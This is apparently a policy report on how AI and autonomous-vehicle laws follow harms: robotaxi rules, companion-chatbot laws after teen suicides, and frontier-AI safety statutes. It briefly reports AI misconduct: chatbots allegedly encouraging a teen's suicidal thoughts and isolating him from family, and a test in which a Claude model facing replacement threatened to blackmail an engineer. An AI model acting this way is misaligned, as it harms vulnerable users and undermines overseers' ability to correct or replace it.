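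| Rule | Problem it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Police may issue a "notice of noncompliance" for a traffic violation, which the company must send to the DMV within 72 hours | Officers had no driver to ticket | The statute sets no fine |
| An emergency phone line must connect callers to a human operator within 30 seconds | Crews struggled to reach anyone who could control a car in their way | A firefighter or officer must stop to make the call |
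| Cars must have a two-way voice link | Officers could not speak to remote staff through the car | Commercial vehicles over 10,000 pounds are exempt |
| A fleet must leave or avoid an area within two minutes of an official message | Cars drove into emergency scenes | A car that has stalled may be unable to leave |
| The DMV may limit a fleet's size, area or speed, or the weather it drives in | Suspending a whole permit was too drastic for smaller failures | The DMV must first learn of the failure |

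A human driver normally pays a fine, so FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'* was too generous when it reported that the notices mirror the consequences human drivers face. Critics told Land Line that the statute does not specify what happens to a company that receives a notice, or to one that fails to report it. Ting answered that with enough data the DMV can track a company's safety and adjust its permits. The notices' force therefore depends on the DMV's power over permits, which it had used against Cruise before the bill existed.

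None of these rules would have stopped the Cruise car from dragging the woman, because they do not require a car to check for someone underneath before it moves after a collision. The notices apply to traffic violations, not to false accounts of a crash. AB 1777 mainly addresses blocked fire engines and traffic offences with no driver to ticket, which were much more common than the crash that drew attention to the industry.

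### Federal rules in 2026

Robotaxis became much more common in 2026, and so did reports of their mistakes. In Texas, Waymo cars tried to enter a Houston car-pool lane the wrong way in March and drove into flood water in April, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Texas legislators had passed that law in 2025, but companies did not need the state's authorisation until late May 2026. In San Francisco, traffic jams on 4 July and malfunctions during a power cut led to public scrutiny, according to DiFeliciantonio's *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (2026).

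NHTSA has responded fastest through its power to investigate defects and oversee recalls. In January 2026 it opened an inquiry after a Waymo car struck a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, according to the NTSB, which is also investigating. On 6 May it opened another into Avride, a smaller developer whose cars had been in 16 crashes in Texas. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* reports that by 20 August Avride had filed a recall of 223 vehicles whose software could change lanes without yielding. A recall of these cars can be a software update, so it can fix vehicles already on the road, which rules for new models often do not.

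NHTSA still has no standard for how well an automated system must drive, but it plans to develop one with tests of "behavioral competencies", the driving skills a car must have. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) links the plan to cars that sped through construction zones, failed to stop for school buses or got in the way of emergency crews. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants the rules finished before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, almost 11 years after Herzberg's death. The first step, according to the Office of Management and Budget, is a request for public comment.

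Meanwhile, the agency is removing rules it considers obsolete. In June 2026 it proposed no longer requiring a manual brake pedal in vehicles that no human will drive. That is reasonable for a car without a driver's seat, and the proposal would keep the braking performance requirements. But removing an old requirement is proving quicker than writing a test of whether the software can drive.

NHTSA has also put informal pressure on companies. In July the US Department of Transportation told them that a car that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public" (Law360, *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*). Later that month Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which would set national procedures for encounters between driverless cars and first responders (ABC7 San Francisco, *New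 federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026). *San Mateo Congressman Introduces Federal Bill Regulating Robotaxis During Emergencies* (Maxwell, 2026) lists the recent Waymo incidents that prompted the bill.

The most important driverless-car bill in Congress is the SELF DRIVE Act, which would be the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of these vehicles, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. It would require each manufacturer to prepare a "safety case", a documented argument that its system is safe. In the draft that Smart Cities Dive described, manufacturers could certify their own safety cases. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that the bill would also override state laws on automated vehicles. A House panel advanced it by 12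 votes to 11 in February 2026, according to Briceno's *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (2026).

A narrower plan for commercial vehicles such as trucks and buses has broader support. The House transportation committee approved it 62 to 2 in May, as part of a large bill to fund roads and public transport. According to *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), the plan would give the government two years to write a standard requiring manufacturers to show that their vehicles are at least as safe as human-driven ones. It would also give NHTSA's crash-reporting requirements a firmer basis.

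Attaching a rule to a bill that Congress has to renew anyway is a good way to get it through a policy window, but disputes over the rest of the bill can also delay the rule. The roads law was due to expire on 30 September, and by July a senior senator was already considering extending it to 11 December (Ogozalek, 2026, *Capito eyes highway extension through Dec. 11 in spending stopgap*). Negotiations ran into further trouble over the summer (Wilson, 2026, *What You Missed in the Transportation Reauthorization This Summer*). On 20 October, Aued (2026) wrote in *Tuesday's Headlines Do the Robot* that cities and states were still filling the gap.

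### Does delay cost lives?

The industry's best argument against strict rules is that human drivers are dangerous too. The NTSB told the Senate that crashes killed 36,560 people in the United States in 2018. Human error played a part in most of those crashes. If automated cars crash less often, each year of delay means more deaths. Those deaths don't create a focusing event, because nobody can identify the people a robotaxi would have saved.

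There is now evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues, researchers at Waymo, compared crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and found 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled what would happen if the United States allowed automated cars once they were 10% safer than the average driver, rather than waiting until they were nearly perfect. In many of their scenarios, the earlier start saved hundreds of thousands of lives over several decades.

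The Waymo study comes from the company itself, and human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, so researchers have to estimate how many to add. These limitations are unlikely to explain away a gap of 85% in serious crashes. Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. Human drivers in the United States kill about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If a fleet were exactly this dangerous, the chance that it would drive *n* miles without a death would be exp(−*rn*), where *r* is the human rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that this chance falls to 5% only at about 275 million miles. The fleet needs more miles than that if it has had any deaths, and a major software change makes the earlier miles less informative.

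Waymo's good average is also little evidence of how safe its competitors are. Uber's test cars had driven only about two million miles by the end of 2017, a few months before one of them killed Herzberg. One death is too few to calculate a rate from, but the NTSB's findings about Uber's procedures give ample reason to think that its cars were much less safe than Waymo's are now. Crash rates leave out other harms, such as delays when a stopped robotaxi blocks an ambulance.

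Business groups argue that different rules in every state will delay safer cars. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter for the Record on SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) supports a federal law partly to prevent this. At the same hearing, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, testified that some of the proposals were "anti-consumer gifts to industry" that would eliminate state and local protections (Brooks, 2026). Other safety advocates say the legislation is moving faster than the technology's safety record warrants, according to Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills*.

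A single national standard would be better than 50 different ones, but none exists yet. If Congress overrides state permits before NHTSA has finished its driving tests, regulators could lose the power that took Cruise's cars off the road and be left with a safety case that the manufacturer certifies itself. Carmakers have certified their own compliance with federal standards for decades, but those standards specify tests that a car can pass or fail.

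The argument about lost lives is much stronger against a general ban than against requiring permits. When California suspended Cruise's permits, Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers in San Francisco.

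## Companion chatbots and the deaths of teenagers

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to AI characters. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of confiding in ChatGPT. Both families sued. A California law on companion chatbots, which can act as a friend or partner, took effect on 1 January 2026, 22 months after Setzer's death.

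### The two lawsuits

Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued in a Florida federal court in October 2024, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The defendants were Character Technologies, which runs the app; its two founders; and Google, which had rehired the founders that year. According to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026), her main allegations were that the app had few if any ways to protect her son or alert an adult, and that the company had designed the chatbot mainly for sexual roleplay while presenting it as a friend, a partner and a psychotherapist.

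Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbot wrote. In May 2025 the judge rejected that defence and let the case proceed on the theory that the app was a defective product. This was an early ruling by a trial judge, so other courts need not follow it. In January 2026 the defendants settled with Garcia and the families in four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The court papers did not disclose the terms, and no court decided whether the app had contributed to Setzer's death.

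Raine's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco state court on 26 August 2025. The seven claims in Raine and Raine's *Complaint* (2025) include defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, all of which rest on older law that covers past conduct. The parents alleged that ChatGPT validated their son's suicidal thoughts, discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his death. They also alleged that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to block conversations about self-harm in the same way, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

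OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in its answer that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it. Both sides could be right about what the chat history contains, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still encourage the user's suicidal thoughts in between.

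The Raine case is moving slowly. In January 2026 a judge grouped it with 12 others (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the court was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. State governments have also sued OpenAI, Florida in June and eight more states in October, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

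### From lawsuit to statute

State Senator Steve Padilla introduced California's bill, SB 243, on 30 January 2025, three months after Garcia sued and before Raine died. A California Legislature committee analysis describes an earlier version that would have required independent audits and banned reward systems that encourage addictive use. Legislators removed both provisions before passing the bill in early September, about two weeks after the Raines sued. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October.

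Raine's father and Garcia testified to the US Senate on 16 September, after California's legislature had voted on its bill. Garcia said companies should be "legally accountable when they knowingly design harmful AI technologies that kill kids", as quoted in *Google and Character.AI negotiate first major settlements in teen chatbot death cases*. The hearing came too late to shape the bill, but it may have made a veto harder.

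The enacted text, California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires companies that offer companion chatbots to:

- tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might take it for a human;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service;
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that they are talking to a machine;
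- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing those minors sexually explicit images or urging them to engage in sexual conduct;
- report each year, from July 2027, how many crisis referrals they made.

SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Unlike Illinois's biometric law, it requires an "injury in fact", which should prevent most suits over violations that harmed nobody.

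Garcia welcomed the law, and CTV News quotes her as saying that a companion chatbot would no longer be able to speak to a child about suicide. The law does less than that, because it requires a company to have a protocol but does not make every harmful message a violation. If OpenAI's account is accurate, ChatGPT was already referring Raine to help, so the referral duty would have added little in his case. James Steyer, founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the law "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids*. He was right that the law was weak, but his description is too harsh, because families can now compare a company's published protocol with what its chatbot did.

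### The vetoed bill and the laws of 2026

Steyer's group had backed a stricter bill, AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. It would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harmful conduct (DLA Piper, 2025), including encouraging self-harm or violence and engaging in sexually explicit exchanges. Newsom vetoed it on the day he signed SB 243. He called such interactions "abhorrent" but feared that the bill might shut minors out of these products altogether, and he promised to work on a new bill in 2026.

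His objection had some merit. Developers cannot guarantee that a language model will never produce a given kind of text, so a cautious company might have excluded children. Common Sense Media blamed lobbying instead. Technology companies and their coalitions had spent at least $2.5 million in six months opposing California's AI bills, according to a campaign group cited by Fortune (2025).

In early 2026 Common Sense Media and OpenAI jointly proposed a ballot measure on chatbots and children. They dropped it after other advocates objected to a company helping to write its own rules. Legislators built on the proposal in a new bill, SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Raine. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026, with OpenAI's support.

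Adam's Law replaces AB 1064's test with a duty to take reasonable measures, similar to the safeguards test in the EU's ban on nudification tools. The measures must address self-harm content, sexual material, romantic roleplay, excessive flattery, and manipulation that isolates a child from family and friends. The California State Senate's *A Victory for Children* says companies must also assess risks before releasing a new chatbot, set time limits that only a parent can change, and submit to independent audits, a requirement that legislators had cut from SB 243.

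Two child advocacy groups told California legislators that a New York bill built on the language of AB 1064, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans 12 categories of chatbot features for minors, including pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm and holding sexual conversations, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the state attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. New York already had a companion chatbot law from 2025, but California's SB 243 was the first with protections designed for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of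 Chatbot Legislation*.

Congress has been slower. In September 2025, the FTC used a power it already had to question several companies about the risks to children. In October, two senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. When Adam's Law passed at the end of August 2026, Padilla said California was "filling the regulatory void" while Washington catered to technology oligarchs.

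### Which chatbots the laws cover

SB 243 covers more than apps like the one Setzer used because it defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do, not by how a company markets it. The system must give "adaptive, human-like responses" and be "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. New York's definition is broader. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes it as covering generative AI that "provides ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs".

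| Product | California's SB 243 | New York's 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Companion app, such as Character.AI | Covered | Covered |
| General assistant that a teenager uses for comfort, such as ChatGPT | Covered if it can sustain a relationship across conversations | Covered |
| Game character that can discuss only the game | Exempt | Probably covered if it runs on generative AI, because games have no exemption |
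| Game character that will discuss anything | Covered if it can meet a player's social needs | Covered |

General assistants are the most important case, because Raine used one. California's definition of a companion chatbot exempts bots "used only" for purposes such as customer service and productivity, and people use ChatGPT for much more than that. The Assembly committee says general-purpose models can be companion chatbots, and TechNet, an industry group that opposed Adam's Law, reads the definition the same way. It would be easier to argue that the definition excludes an assistant with no memory of earlier conversations. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, warned before the signing that the definition might even cover chatbots on business websites.

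The game exemption is well drafted. It does not cover characters that can discuss mental health, self-harm, sexually explicit conduct or other subjects unrelated to the game, so a developer cannot avoid the law by putting a companion inside a game. New York's ban on pretending to be human may go too far in games, because it could apply to an AI-voiced knight who tells a 15-year-old player that he is a man.

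SB 243 imposes narrow duties, though its definitions are not narrow. The duties cover suicide, self-harm, sexual content and mistaking a machine for a person, which were the main complaints in the Setzer case. They do not cover chatbots that encourage violence, although a Texas family had alleged in 2024 that one told their son that killing his parents would be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about other reports from parents, including chatbots that encouraged eating disorders and one that told a child to stop taking prescribed medication. The 2026 laws cover more of these harms, but mainly for children. Adults still have little protection beyond SB 243's suicide protocol, although another case before California's legislators concerned a 23-year-old man.

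### Why the response was quick

SB 243 came 22 months after Setzer's death. By comparison, the federal crash-reporting order came 39 months after Elaine Herzberg's death, and Detroit's rules came 53 months after Robert Williams's arrest. New Jersey's deepfake law came only 17 months after the Westfield case, but by then people had been making sexual deepfakes for years. Similarly, another teenager had died before Setzer. Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023 after months of using Character.AI, and her family sued only in September 2025. Counted from her death, the lag was 26 months.

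Herzberg and Williams were also identifiable victims, so that cannot explain the difference. Setzer and Raine were children, and their parents were willing to campaign for years. The parents also had organised allies. Common Sense Media and the American Academy of Pediatrics in California had supported an earlier version of SB 243. Contra Costa News (2025) reported that after the veto of AB 1064, Common Sense Media promised to keep working with "courageous parents" until the bill became law. Many legislators regretted having acted late on social media, and Padilla presented Adam's Law as a way to avoid repeating that disaster. Adam's Law passed the Senate 39–0 and the Assembly 64–4.

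The lawsuits gave legislators a written record of the product's behaviour, which they rarely have. Cruise controlled the video of its crash, and a person wrongly matched by facial recognition may never see the search. Families can often find a chatbot transcript on a child's phone, as Raine's parents did. Their lawyers quoted the transcript in the complaint, and the Assembly committee's analysis of Adam's Law then reproduced part of Raine's final exchange.

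Plaintiffs choose which passages of a transcript to quote, and the committee's analysis does not mention OpenAI's response that its chatbot suggested seeking help more than 100 times over the full chat history. A transcript is good evidence of what a chatbot wrote, but much weaker evidence of what caused a death. Trials would test both sides' accounts, but settlements like Garcia's usually end the search for documents and leave legislators with only the allegations.

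The lawsuits also led companies to change their products before any new law did. OpenAI described the safeguards it planned on the day the Raines sued, and announced parental controls a week later. Character.AI said in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18.

Speed had a price, since SB 243 passed without its strongest duties. The legislature needed another 11 months to enact the rest.

### Age checks, privacy and access to help

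SB 243's protections for minors apply only to users a company knows are minors, which gives companies a reason not to check users' ages. New York removes that incentive by applying its restrictions to anyone whose age the company has not checked, but adults must then prove their age or accept a restricted chatbot. To limit the intrusion, the state requires companies to offer a method that needs no government identification and to delete the age data afterwards.

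California relies on an age signal from the user's device. From 2027, parents who set up a phone or computer for a child can enter an age bracket, which the system passes to apps without identifying the child. This collects much less data, though a teenager who borrows an adult's laptop will register as an adult.

Telling parents about a child's conversations raises a harder privacy problem, because some teenagers confide in a chatbot out of fear of a parent and may stop if they expect it to report them. The July draft of Adam's Law would have required companies to alert parents with linked accounts to a "substantial risk" of any of several harms, including severe emotional harm. The final version makes a sensible compromise for cases where a life may be at stake, requiring notice only of a credible threat of imminent self-harm or of self-harm the company knows has occurred.

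Privacy can also conflict with accountability. Under the July draft, companies would have deleted a child's conversations from their systems within 48 hours by default. That would have protected children from having their confessions stored or sold, but could have destroyed the kind of record the Raines used to build their case.

Critics object that restrictions may take away a useful source of help. Roughly half of teenagers report using companion chatbots, according to figures the committee cites, and some value them for comfort when nobody else is available. Industry groups complained that the draft's ban on trying to "diagnose or treat" a child did not separate dangerous advice from ordinary good-faith answers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation similarly warned that a social media bill Newsom signed the same day would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences".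 Supporters can reply that the chatbot laws leave the products available and that a referral to a crisis line adds help. That reply is persuasive for referrals, but less so for rules that might lead a nervous company to end the conversation whenever a teenager mentions feeling hopeless.

Teenagers whom a chatbot has helped do not appear in lawsuits, just as nobody can name the people a robotaxi has saved. Waymo has published crash rates, but chatbot companies have released nothing as useful on whether their products prevent more self-harm than they encourage. TechNet complained, fairly, that California was adding a second law before it had any evidence on how the first, SB 243, was working. The first reports under SB 243 are due in July 2027, but they will not show whether chatbots prevent more self-harm than they encourage. Legislators kept only the count of referrals and dropped a requirement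 in a 2025 draft that companies count how often a chatbot itself raised suicide with a user.

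## AI laws written before the harm, and the argument for waiting

Some of the most ambitious AI laws did not follow a disaster, which makes them exceptions to the usual pattern. The European Union proposed its AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws to prevent AI catastrophes without waiting for one. But most of these laws ended up weaker or later than their drafters intended.

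### The EU AI Act

Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in July 2019, as a candidate to lead the European Commission, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It wanted a single set of rules before member states wrote 27 different ones, and it hoped that companies elsewhere would follow them, as many had done with the GDPR. The proposal preceded only some of the harms, because simpler systems had already caused others. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned because its tax authority, guided partly by a risk-scoring algorithm, had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud.

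The proposal treated AI much as EU law treats lifts or toys. It sorted systems by the purpose their makers intended, banned a few uses, set detailed requirements for high-risk ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. This works when a product has one purpose. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could write a love letter or rank job applicants. Under the 2021 text, OpenAI's main duty would have been to ensure that users knew they were talking to a machine. Although the release had injured nobody, it was sudden and public enough to meet most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event.

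The European Parliament added duties for the underlying models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for voluntary codes instead, partly to protect young European developers such as Mistral, but negotiators settled on binding rules in December. Anyone who sells a general-purpose model in the EU must document it, give information to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and summarise the training data. Makers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

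A code of practice from July 2025 gives the details, and developers may sign it or prove in some other way that they comply with the Act. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that a signatory must define tiers of risk by what a model can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and estimate when it might build a model that goes beyond the highest tier. The code also requires a report within two days if a model seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure.

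The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began a year later, 32 months after ChatGPT's release. The high-risk rules, which the Commission had planned from the start, were due in August 2026, but the 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, 79 and 87 months after the proposal. Legislators added the general-purpose chapter in a hurry after ChatGPT's release drew wide attention, yet it took effect years before the high-risk rules are due to, even though experts had prepared those rules without such pressure. This is partly because the high-risk rules are more detailed and depend on technical standards that were late.

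### California's two attempts

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have been the first American law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, lists what SB 1047 would have required. Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and would have had to hire an independent auditor. A new state board would have updated the definition of a covered model. If a model caused death or serious damage, the developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or about $10 million for the cheapest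 model covered.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, which OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed, on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than their use. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, while a large one would face strict rules even for the most basic functions.

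Newsom then asked three experts, from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, to lead a study of the subject. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener wrote many of their recommendations into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applies its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom's objection to the first bill therefore applies at least as well to the second. The two bills differ much more in what they require of companies than in which companies they cover.

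The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The developer chooses what the framework contains. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model and, about every three months, send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control.

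Legislators could cite experiments but no victims. The Assembly committee described a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without specialist training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. It also described researchers who altered a drug-design program to search for toxic molecules and had 40,000 candidate chemical weapons six hours later. In a test by Anthropic, a Claude model that was about to be replaced threatened to blackmail an engineer. These results don't prove that a novice could build a weapon or that a model would threaten blackmail in ordinary use. The chemical experiment supports Newsom's objection more than it supports SB 53, because the researchers used a small, specialised program that the law does not cover.

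The bill also passed more easily because it required little that was new. According to its findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic supported it. To address other companies' objections, legislators removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

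One of the cuts fits badly with the law's purpose. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But the theft of a model or a loss of control over one counts only if it causes death or injury. A developer that lost control of a model and regained it before anyone was hurt would usually have nothing to report, unless the model had deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. The definition therefore leaves out most near misses, which are the events a government could learn most from before a first disaster.

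### New York and Illinois

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that was stronger than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto it or replace its entire text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The compromise kept several of New York's provisions, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, but took much of its language from California. Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025, and an amendment made the agreed changes on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

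Andrews reported in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that technology companies' pressure had weakened the text, but pressure from Washington may have helped it pass. Hochul signed it eight days after President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy of minimal regulation (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). In an X post quoted in Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), she wrote that the federal government did not care about protecting people from AI and that she did. A politician can evidently claim credit for acting before anyone is harmed when there is an opponent to contrast with.

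Illinois copied the same model and added to it. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, must have access to unredacted documents, and must say whether the developer has substantially complied. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two states. But a company that faithfully follows a poor framework still passes the audit, as Scott Wisor, an advocate who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty (2026) in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*.

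| Bill | Status | Main duty | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Not to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% |
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | To publish and follow a safety framework | 15 days | $1 million |
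| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | To publish and follow a safety framework | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts in stages from 1 January 2027 | To publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit (both from 2028) | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois is a less pure example of early action than California. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, told Dougherty that the harms were not theoretical, citing an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and the use of AI to attack a municipal water utility. But the bill defines catastrophic risk the same way California does. A chatbot that encouraged a gunman would probably fall outside that definition, because the gunman would be the one committing the crime and would be unlikely to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Didech was therefore using recent events to win support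 for a law about much larger ones.

The House passed the bill unanimously and only five senators opposed it. OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, supported this bill. By then the companies expected some state regulation and mainly wanted the states' rules to be consistent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a "common state-level regulatory model". Once California had worked out the definitions, other legislatures could adopt them without waiting for a disaster or doing much drafting of their own.

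### Blinding lasers and British self-driving cars

Countries have sometimes banned a weapon before anyone used it. By the early 1990s several armies were developing lasers that could permanently blind soldiers. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the idea of a ban in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross spent years gathering evidence from eye specialists and military experts. In October 1995 governments adopted a protocol to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which took effect in 1998. The protocol bans the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. More than 100 countries have joined.

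The ban is narrow, so armies gave up little. It allows lasers that guide bombs, measure distances or disable an enemy's optical equipment, even if they sometimes blind people. A Chinese company was marketing a blinding laser in 1995 and the United States had its own programmes, so the danger was close, but no army relied on these weapons yet. Doctors already knew what a laser does to a retina, so the effect on a victim was certain and easy to imagine. AI catastrophes are much harder to describe in advance.

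Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, before the country had any driverless cars in commercial service. The government had announced the legal review behind it on 6 March 2018, 12 days before Elaine Herzberg died in Arizona. Two law reform commissions then worked on the review for almost four years. Under the Act, a company must get authorisation for a self-driving vehicle and take legal responsibility for how it drives. A person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences while the car drives itself. Official inspectors will investigate incidents to learn from them rather than to assign blame.

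Because Britain was legislating slightly behind the leaders, the commissions could study other countries' mistakes, but the disadvantage was delay. The government aims to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, more than nine years after the review began. Passengers in San Francisco were riding in driverless taxis long before that.

### What made early action possible

In each of these cases, someone had time to prepare a proposal before the political opportunity arose. Cairney and Zahariadis's point that the solution may need to exist beforehand also applies here, though the opportunity came from a product launch, a veto or a quarrel with Washington rather than a death.

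It mattered at least as much that these laws required little change when they passed. California's large developers already wrote safety frameworks, no army depended on blinding lasers, and Britain had no robotaxi fleets to disrupt. San Francisco's police were not using facial recognition when the city banned it. These cases fit the half of the Collingridge dilemma that says a technology is easier to control before it is widely used. SB 1047, by contrast, would have forced companies to withhold a dangerous product, and the governor vetoed it even though he agreed with its aim. The EU's high-risk rules are the main counterexample because legislators passed them even though they are expensive, but legislators then postponed them shortly before companies would have had to comply.

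A government may also act early for reasons that have little to do with safety. In August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, China began requiring companies to register any public generative AI service that could influence opinion, and to pass a security assessment before releasing it. Zhang and colleagues call this approach pre-emptive. The assessment covers discrimination, reliability and whether a model upholds "core socialist values". A state that wants to control what people read has a motive to regulate chatbots quickly, and democracies mostly lack that motive.

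### The case for waiting

Early laws often aim at the wrong target. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht traces how each version of the EU AI Act suited the technology of a year or two earlier. Lawmakers first regulated systems with particular uses, but general-purpose models then became more important. They added rules for models based on the computing used in training, and developers then found they could get much better results by letting a finished model do more computing while it answered.

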